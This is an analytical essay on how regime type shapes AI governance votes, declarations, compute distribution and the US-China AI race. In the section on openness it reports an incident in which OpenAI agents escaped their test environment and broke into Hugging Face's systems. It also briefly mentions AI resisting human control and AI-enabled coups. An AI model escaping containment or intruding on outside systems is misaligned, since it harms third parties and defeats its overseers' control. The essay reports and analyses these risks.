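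The same pattern appeared in Geneva in 2026. Before a review conference that November, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. V-Dem classifies six as democracies and Mexico as a borderline case. The democracies in the group did what the theory predicts, but none of the seven states is a leading military power.

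The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the existing draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That same month, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

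By November, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference agreed only to two more years of talks and left open whether any rules would be binding (The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

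The Geneva forum decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement (Newsday, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be only 28%. Turning another ten autocracies into democracies would therefore achieve little if Russia continued to object. Two democracies also objected in this case.

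The willing states could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. They would not need the consent of Russia or the United States. But such a treaty would at first bind mainly the states least likely to build the weapons.

### AI in nuclear command

On the same day as the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of those systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Five of the nine opponents were democracies (Argentina, Britain, France, Israel and the United States) and four were autocracies (Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea and Russia).

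About 6% of democracies and 5% of autocracies voted no. The gap was much larger between states with and without nuclear weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no (all but China, India and Pakistan), compared with three of the other 184 UN members.

The opponents did not necessarily want machines to decide on a nuclear launch. Britain, France and the United States had said in 2022 that people would remain in control of such decisions, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for their two countries. The US-China agreement, like the main nuclear treaties of the Cold War, was between a democracy and an autocracy. But it had no inspections and no agreed definition of control, so it is hard to say what would violate it.

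A third resolution that day, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It arranged informal talks in Geneva. The five states that voted against it, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, also voted against the other two resolutions.

The United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said the new one risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects the vote to President Trump's call for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI. If Klare is right, a democracy opposed even talks about limits because it believed it was in a race. The hopeful argument depends on democracies being more restrained in exactly that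 situation.

### When an autocracy writes the text

In late November 2026, another UN committee, which handles economic questions, voted on a draft about governing non-military AI. Russia wrote the draft and Western countries opposed it, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The committee approved it 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Counting abstentions, 43% of those voting supported it, compared with 93% for the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

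The draft's contents do not obviously explain such a division. It supported an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The General Assembly had created both bodies without a vote in August 2025, so European governments had already accepted them when they objected to the Russian text. They may have disliked particular wording, or the larger UN role they thought it implied. But Russia's authorship probably mattered too, which would fit Risse's finding that democracies back nuclear limits only when democracies lead the effort.

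The invasion of Ukraine explains European hostility toward Russia in 2026 at least as well as Russia's type of government does. Democracies do not always reject texts written by autocracies. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution limited anything that the two governments wanted to do, which probably made it easier for them to support each other's texts.

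China has made larger proposals. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it called for a leading role for the UN and equal rights for all countries to develop AI, whatever their political system. In 2025 it added an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. These proposals are more supportive of international rules than any recent US proposal, but they also serve China's interests. China has reason to ask for equal access because the United States, its main rival, is trying to cut it off from advanced chips.

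China has been more guarded on weapons. It abstained from votes on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It has proposed banning only a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons, which would have to be lethal, operate without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once started, strike indiscriminately and change their own behaviour by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban.

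### Who signed the declarations

Outside the UN, governments choose whom to invite as well as which texts to sign, so signature counts are harder to interpret than votes. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. By V-Dem's 2025 classification, 18 of the 28 countries were democracies and 10 were autocracies, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Britain wanted China to attend because of its importance to AI, but some other democracies had doubts about inviting it.

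The table covers the main declarations and one treaty.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| American declaration on military AI | 2023 | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul summit, ministers' statement | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Yes | No |
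| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | No | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | No | No |

The United States signed seven of these ten texts and China signed four. But this comparison favours the United States, because one of the texts was its own and another came from a European organisation that had included the United States, but not China, in the drafting. Without those two, the United States signed five and China four.

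The American record depends much more on the date. The United States signed all six texts under President Biden and has signed one of four under President Trump. From one presidency to the next, China moved in the opposite direction on civilian AI, declining to sign in Seoul and then signing in Paris and New Delhi. Whether each country holds competitive elections did not change.

Governments can also refuse to sign an agreement for opposite reasons. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, which about 60 countries supported. Vice President J. D. Vance had warned the summit against too much regulation. Britain complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and said too little about national security. A simple count would score the two refusals as agreement between democracies, even though the United States wanted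 less from the text and Britain wanted more.

The texts that both leading countries supported were generally the least demanding. More than 80 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which is voluntary and mostly concerns the benefits of AI and access to it. The February 2026 meeting on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, produced more practical principles on matters such as human responsibility for weapons and testing them before use. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, though they included some militarily strong democracies, namely Britain, France and Germany.

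The Council of Europe convention comes closest to being an agreement among democracies only. The council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and its convention is the only text in the table designed to bind the states that ratify it. Early signatories included Britain, Israel, Norway and the United States. V-Dem counts nearly all the early signatories as democracies, with Georgia an exception. This is what the pair claim predicts, since governments with similar courts and ideas about rights managed to write a treaty together.

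The Council of Europe's convention on AI aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies and companies use AI, and has little to do with a technology race. It excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, so a government could comply fully and still race to build military AI. Membership in the convention is also a poor test of a government's willingness to accept rules on AI, because the Council admits only states that commit themselves to democratic standards, and it expelled Russia in 2022.

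The Paris Call of November 2026 is more relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Most democracies did not sign, so being a democracy was not enough to make a government join.

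### Power, allies and changes of government

The votes on nuclear command and on autonomous weapons both suggest that a state's weapons predict its diplomatic positions better than its type of government does. Nuclear weapons are a crude measure of military power, but they are easy to count. The next table shows how many states in each group voted no or abstained.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
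| Democracies (85) | 7 (8%) | 4 (5%) |
| Autocracies (87) | 11 (13%) | 9 (10%) |
| Nuclear-armed states (9) | 5 (56%) | 5 (56%) |
| All other UN members (184) | 13 (7%) | 8 (4%) |

The gap in support between nuclear-armed states and the rest is about ten times the gap between autocracies and democracies. Regime type may still matter among nuclear-armed states. In 2024, four of the five nuclear-armed autocracies withheld support, compared with one of the four nuclear-armed democracies, Israel. In 2025, three of the autocracies and two of the democracies did so. These groups are so small that a single election removed most of the difference between them.

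Power helps explain these votes because states that can't build a weapon give up little by limiting it. This also affects how we should interpret the high support among democracies, since many of them are small or rely on an ally for their defence. If Costa Rica became an autocracy, it would still have no army and strong reasons to want limits on other countries' autonomous weapons.

A dangerous neighbour can also make a democracy reluctant. Five of the seven democracies that abstained in 2024 (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania) are on NATO's eastern side. Ukraine, which was using drones in large numbers against Russia, also abstained. By 2025 Poland was the only one of these six countries still abstaining, although the war continued, so fear of Russia does not fully explain the abstentions.

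Alliances explain less of the voting than we might expect. When the United States moved from yes to no on autonomous weapons, no other NATO member voted no. The only two that abstained, Poland and Türkiye, had also abstained the year before. Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is close to Trump, did move from yes to abstention. Milei was already in office when Argentina voted yes in 2024, so a change of government there can't explain the switch, but the one in Washington might.

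A change of government is the simplest explanation for the shift in how the United States voted on mild resolutions. V-Dem also recorded a steep fall in American democracy in 2025, which could fit the theory that less liberal states are less willing to accept limits. Both changes followed from the same election, so the votes are not enough to separate their effects. But the United States had already resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons for years, under presidents of both parties and while V-Dem still rated it a liberal democracy, and the election did not change that position. Human Rights Watch lists it with India, Israel and Russia among the states that repeatedly blocked negotiations.

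The United States has a lasting reason to be wary of limits on AI because it leads the industry, but it also led in 2023, when it signed every agreement. Some American companies also differ from their government, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call. Industry could still matter more as the stakes rise, because a lead that seemed modest in 2023 may seem too valuable to risk in 2026, whichever party is in power.

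Trump's recent statements leave some room for agreement. In early November 2026 he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The condition about China matters most for a race, because a government that will accept limits only if its rival is limited too needs a way to check what the rival is doing. None of the declarations in the table provides one.

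On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), says Britain will pursue the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. V-Dem counts 12 of the G20's 19 member countries as democracies and seven as autocracies, including China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia. A compact signed only by the democracies would be of limited use in a race between the United States and China, even if the United States signed.

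## Regime type among the leading AI developers

Companies in two countries, the United States and China, lead the competition to build frontier AI. A chart by Poleg shows that these countries account for almost all of the computing power behind well-known AI models. The United States is a democracy, while China is a closed autocracy.

### Who has the computing power

Training and running frontier AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so where those chips are roughly indicates which countries can compete. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

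The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because China reveals little about them. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. If the 10% figure omits all of those chips, China's true share would be about 14%, still far behind.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how democratic the world looks when weighted by computing power. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for 2025 was 0.57 for the United States and 0.04 for China. If *x* is the average score of the countries with the remaining 18%, the weighted average is

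0.72 × 0.57 + 0.10 × 0.04 + 0.18 × *x*.

If the remaining countries, which include both European democracies and Gulf monarchies, have an average democracy score of 0.5, the result is 0.50. Any average from 0.1 to 0.8 gives a result between 0.43 and 0.56. By this measure the world looks more democratic than the plain country average of 0.37 suggests. At least 72% of AI computing power is in democracies, compared with 26% of the world's people.

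But that result depends almost entirely on one country, as the effects of three changes show.

| Change in Liberal Democracy Index | Effect on the weighted average |
|---|---|
| United States falls from 0.75 to 0.57, as in 2025 | −0.13 |
| China rises from 0.04 to 0.57 | +0.05 |
| All other countries rise from an average of 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.05 |

If the United States stopped being a democracy, the share of computing power in democracies would drop from at least 72% to at most 28%, and to 18% if China stayed an autocracy.

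A data centre's location is also an imperfect guide to who controls it. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of their data centres are outside the United States.

### Why new democracies elsewhere would change little

Most existing democracies are not in the race either. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition* that Europe's major known AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major known sites in operation. If Thailand or Uganda became a democracy, it would join the many democracies that can't compete at the frontier, and the race between the United States and China would still be between a democracy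 and an autocracy.

A few other countries matter as suppliers or hosts. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Taiwan is already a democracy, so the regime change to worry about there is a Chinese takeover. The United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, ranks with the United States as the most attractive place to build data centres in Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's financial model, largely because projects there finish quickly. Germany ranks last because its projects take longest, so democracies evidently differ in how fast they build. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

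### Whether democracy slows or steadies a developer

Comparing the United States with China reveals little about the effect of democracy, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. China trails in computing power partly because American export controls limit the chips it can buy. If its companies train models more slowly, the reason may be a shortage of chips rather than its regime.

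US rules for AI developers appear to be unstable. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order about 15 months later, in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Yet the Trump administration has also restricted AI models. In 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). The executive branch made these decisions, and an autocracy can make similar ones. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group's share sale two days before the shares were due to start trading.

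Openness may be a more distinctive advantage of democracies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report, outside evaluators investigated, and within weeks a rival company's chief executive cited the incident as a reason to slow down. Soviet officials, by contrast, hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for 13 years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that a race led by autocracies is more dangerous because autocracies tend to hide failures. But the OpenAI incident was hard to conceal because it had a victim outside the company. It is less clear whether American companies would be as open about an accident that stayed inside their laboratories.

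### Binding rules in three places

If democracies were more careful with AI, their laws might show it. The table compares the main binding rules for developers of advanced models.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | State laws, especially California's SB 53 | National rules on algorithms and generative AI | AI Act |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Register public services and pass a security assessment | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents |
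| Main concern | Catastrophic accidents and misuse | Political content and social order | Safety and fundamental rights |
| Important gap | No general federal law | Research not offered to the public | Military and national-security uses |

Companies must do more before launching a chatbot in China than in the United States. But China's 2023 measures on generative AI mainly concern what users might read. They require content to reflect "core socialist values" and don't apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore comply fully while taking serious risks in its internal research.

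California's AI law, in force since January 2026, targets catastrophic risks more directly. It protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on a data centre. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union's rules are the broadest, and fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. American companies that sell in Europe have to comply, so European voters have some influence over frontier AI development. But the rules mostly apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a company can still train a more powerful model and use it in its own research.

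None of these laws limits how fast companies may improve their models. The comparison partly supports the single-state claim, since the rules most concerned with accidents come from democracies. However, the strictest of these rules come from a group of democracies with little of the computing power.

### What voters want

Americans appear more cautious about AI than their federal government. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll was headlined *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

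Voters' views sometimes influence Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But few people choose a president because of AI policy, while companies and investors care about it a great deal. In 2025, supporters of light regulation launched a campaign group with more than $100 million. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

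About four in five respondents in the Gallup survey also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A president can therefore claim to be following public opinion whether they speed up development or slow it down.

A democratic China would not necessarily be more cautious about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population as a whole, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticise a government priority. Still, the survey offers no reason to expect that Chinese voters would demand a slowdown.

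### Companies that want a common brake

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down later and, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, not for an immediate slowdown.

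The signatories' reason was that each company and country faces heavy pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among American companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

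Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that month, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with autocracies. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support.

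On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four companies agree to delay better products, customers get less for their money, whatever the companies' motive. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work. However, public statements in favour of a slowdown do not by themselves prove an agreement, and competitors may lawfully campaign together for a new law.

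In this case, the rule of law makes restraint harder. A Chinese leader could order several companies to slow down without worrying that their customers would sue. But the law also protects the public from companies that might use safety as an excuse to limit competition. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and argues that the industry should not regulate itself.

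Congress could resolve the conflict by setting a common limit or allowing supervised agreements. It has made exceptions to antitrust law before. During the Covid pandemic, the government used one to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators.

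The government's first response was a voluntary accord, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September and which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

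In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would limit how quickly AI may help build its successors. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). One company can evidently hold back for a while, but the question behind the employees' letter is whether it can sustain repeated delays while its rivals continue.

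### The case for a democratic lead

Many people who want more caution in AI development also want democracies to stay ahead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply, develop AI quickly and deny its rivals access to key equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that joined it. Eventually, its rivals would be better off joining than continuing to compete.

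One argument for this strategy is that whoever leads will influence how people use the technology, and a dictatorship might use it for permanent repression. Another is that a developer with a comfortable lead can give up some of that lead to take precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead in this way and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead allows the leader to take more care.

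Amodei later supported slowing AI development while keeping a lead over authoritarian states. In November 2026, Amodei still opposed a general pause and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei wanted the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Export controls can support a slowdown because a rival with fewer chips has more difficulty overtaking a company that stops to run tests.

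The American lead has so far led to little caution, however. The United States gained an even larger share of new computing power in 2026 while employees were warning that no company could risk slowing down. Anthropic's closest competitors include OpenAI and Google, which have access to the same American chips. A national lead over China gives a company little room for caution if another American company is only weeks behind. To use its lead for safety, the country would need a rule that applied to all of these companies.

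### The case against racing for it

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, answered Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so the first country to build it would lose along with everyone else. He proposed that the United States and China each impose safety standards on their own companies instead. In his view, neither would need to trust the other at first, because each government has a selfish reason to stop its companies from building something it can't control. This argument doesn't depend on regime type, though it requires both governments to take the danger seriously.

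Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing more dangerous. If spies can steal the leader's work, the lead will not last. If they can't, a rival facing permanent defeat may attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. The United States could avoid both problems only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project or expected to win.

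They also give a numerical example of why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider both outcomes equally terrible, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse that decision, so the argument for racing depends on how well each side can verify the other's compliance.

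In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match the best people at every mental task.) The next table compares their illustrative payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma with those Katzke and Futerman use for a trust dilemma.

| Outcome for one state | Racing view | Trust dilemma |
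|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Under the racing view, a state does better by racing no matter what its rival does. In the trust dilemma, it does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will hold back too. The threshold is this low because racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

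Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers, such as preventive war and AI that resists human control, and overestimate what the winner would gain. They also argue that a rival's decision to race is not fixed, because China is more likely to race if the United States does.

Rendall and colleagues see a further weakness in bargaining from strength. The United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to want those rules, and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. The safety of a democratic lead therefore depends on the priorities of the government that holds it.

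The critics argue persuasively that a race for total dominance would be reckless, but less persuasively that an agreement would last. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor. A modest American lead, protected by export controls and used to improve safety, may avoid some of the dangers of an all-out race. It could still frighten China, especially if American leaders describe it as a path to dominance.

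### Showing a rival that it is safe

A leading state might reduce the fear of defeat by making a believable promise about how it would use its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use advanced AI to threaten another country's survival. A state could keep this promise while developing AI at full speed, so the promise would address the fear of defeat but not the risk of accidents. In the race models, it would work mainly by lowering enmity.

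Patell and Guest identify two problems with such promises. AI could make a country so powerful that today's penalties would no longer matter to it, and a country's intentions could change. Both problems also apply to audience costs. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other countries might have no later chance to retaliate.

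An imperfect promise could still prevent a war if the rival is uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and a 30% chance that it would then use that power to threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 6%. If China would attack at any risk above 5%, the United States only needs to persuade China to lower its 30% estimate to 20%, which reduces the combined risk to 4%.

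Elections make it more obvious that a government's intentions can change. China can follow debates in Congress, but it knows that a new president may reverse American policy. Legal limits on the use of force might reassure it more than a president's statement, provided Congress and the courts enforced them. The recent fall in V-Dem's score for legislative limits on the American president therefore matters to foreign governments as well as to Americans.

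Openness helps only if it covers the relevant systems. Companies can publish the rules their models are supposed to follow, and Patell and Guest suggest that these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. But a published rule for a chatbot reveals little about a secret military system. Foreign governments also may not distinguish between companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which developed the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as part of American state power.

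The evaluators that Amodei proposes could check a company's conduct without publishing its secrets. But China would have to trust them and might demand its own inspectors, which would revive the conflict between inspection and security. Large data centres are easier to observe under any type of government because they use so much electricity.

Sharing safety research is an easier signal for a country to send. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a dangerous technology, so sharing this information helped the United States too. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could be useful for the same reason, and neither it nor sharing safety research requires both countries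 to be democracies.

### How AI could change regimes

In the hopeful argument, regime type influences the race, but AI may also influence regime type. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest, and that places that had bought more of it then had less unrest in conditions that normally favour protests, such as good weather. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software for both commercial customers and the government.

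These results suggest that an autocracy and its AI industry can strengthen each other. If so, AI makes democratization in China less likely and makes China a stronger competitor. The study covers only one technology used for policing, and frontier AI could have different effects. People might use AI to organise or to get around censorship, but the government controls which services they can legally use.

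AI could also weaken democracy from within. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems could replace many of these people, so a small group might seize or keep power with little help. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes this more likely, because a secret and hurried project gives Congress, courts or voters less chance to set limits.

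Amodei shares part of this concern. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his warning that people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether their institutions are ready. But in September 2026 he also expected well-managed AI to help bring about "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". The outcome probably depends on who controls the systems and whether those systems refuse illegal orders, and a race leaves less time to settle either question.

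### Whether regimes can change in time

Even a successful transition to democracy in China might finish after advanced AI arrives. Full transitions in V-Dem's data have often taken eight to ten years. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. If a Chinese transition took eight years, it would have to start by 2039 to finish by then. Many people now expect such AI within a decade, in which case the transition would have to start by about 2028.

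Those forecasts may be wrong, but recent progress has been much faster than most political change. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier and now produce most of the code at the leading AI companies. V-Dem's data show no sign so far of a transition to democracy in China.

A democratic transition that began just before the decisive stage of a race could also be dangerous. Other governments tend to doubt a new democracy's threats and may also doubt its promises. If China were democratizing, leaders competing for votes could accuse one another of letting the United States win, while American leaders could struggle to work out who controlled China's laboratories.

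The United States may be the country where a change in regime type is most likely to come soon enough to affect the race. Its democracy score could recover after an election or fall further, and it has most of the world's AI computing power.
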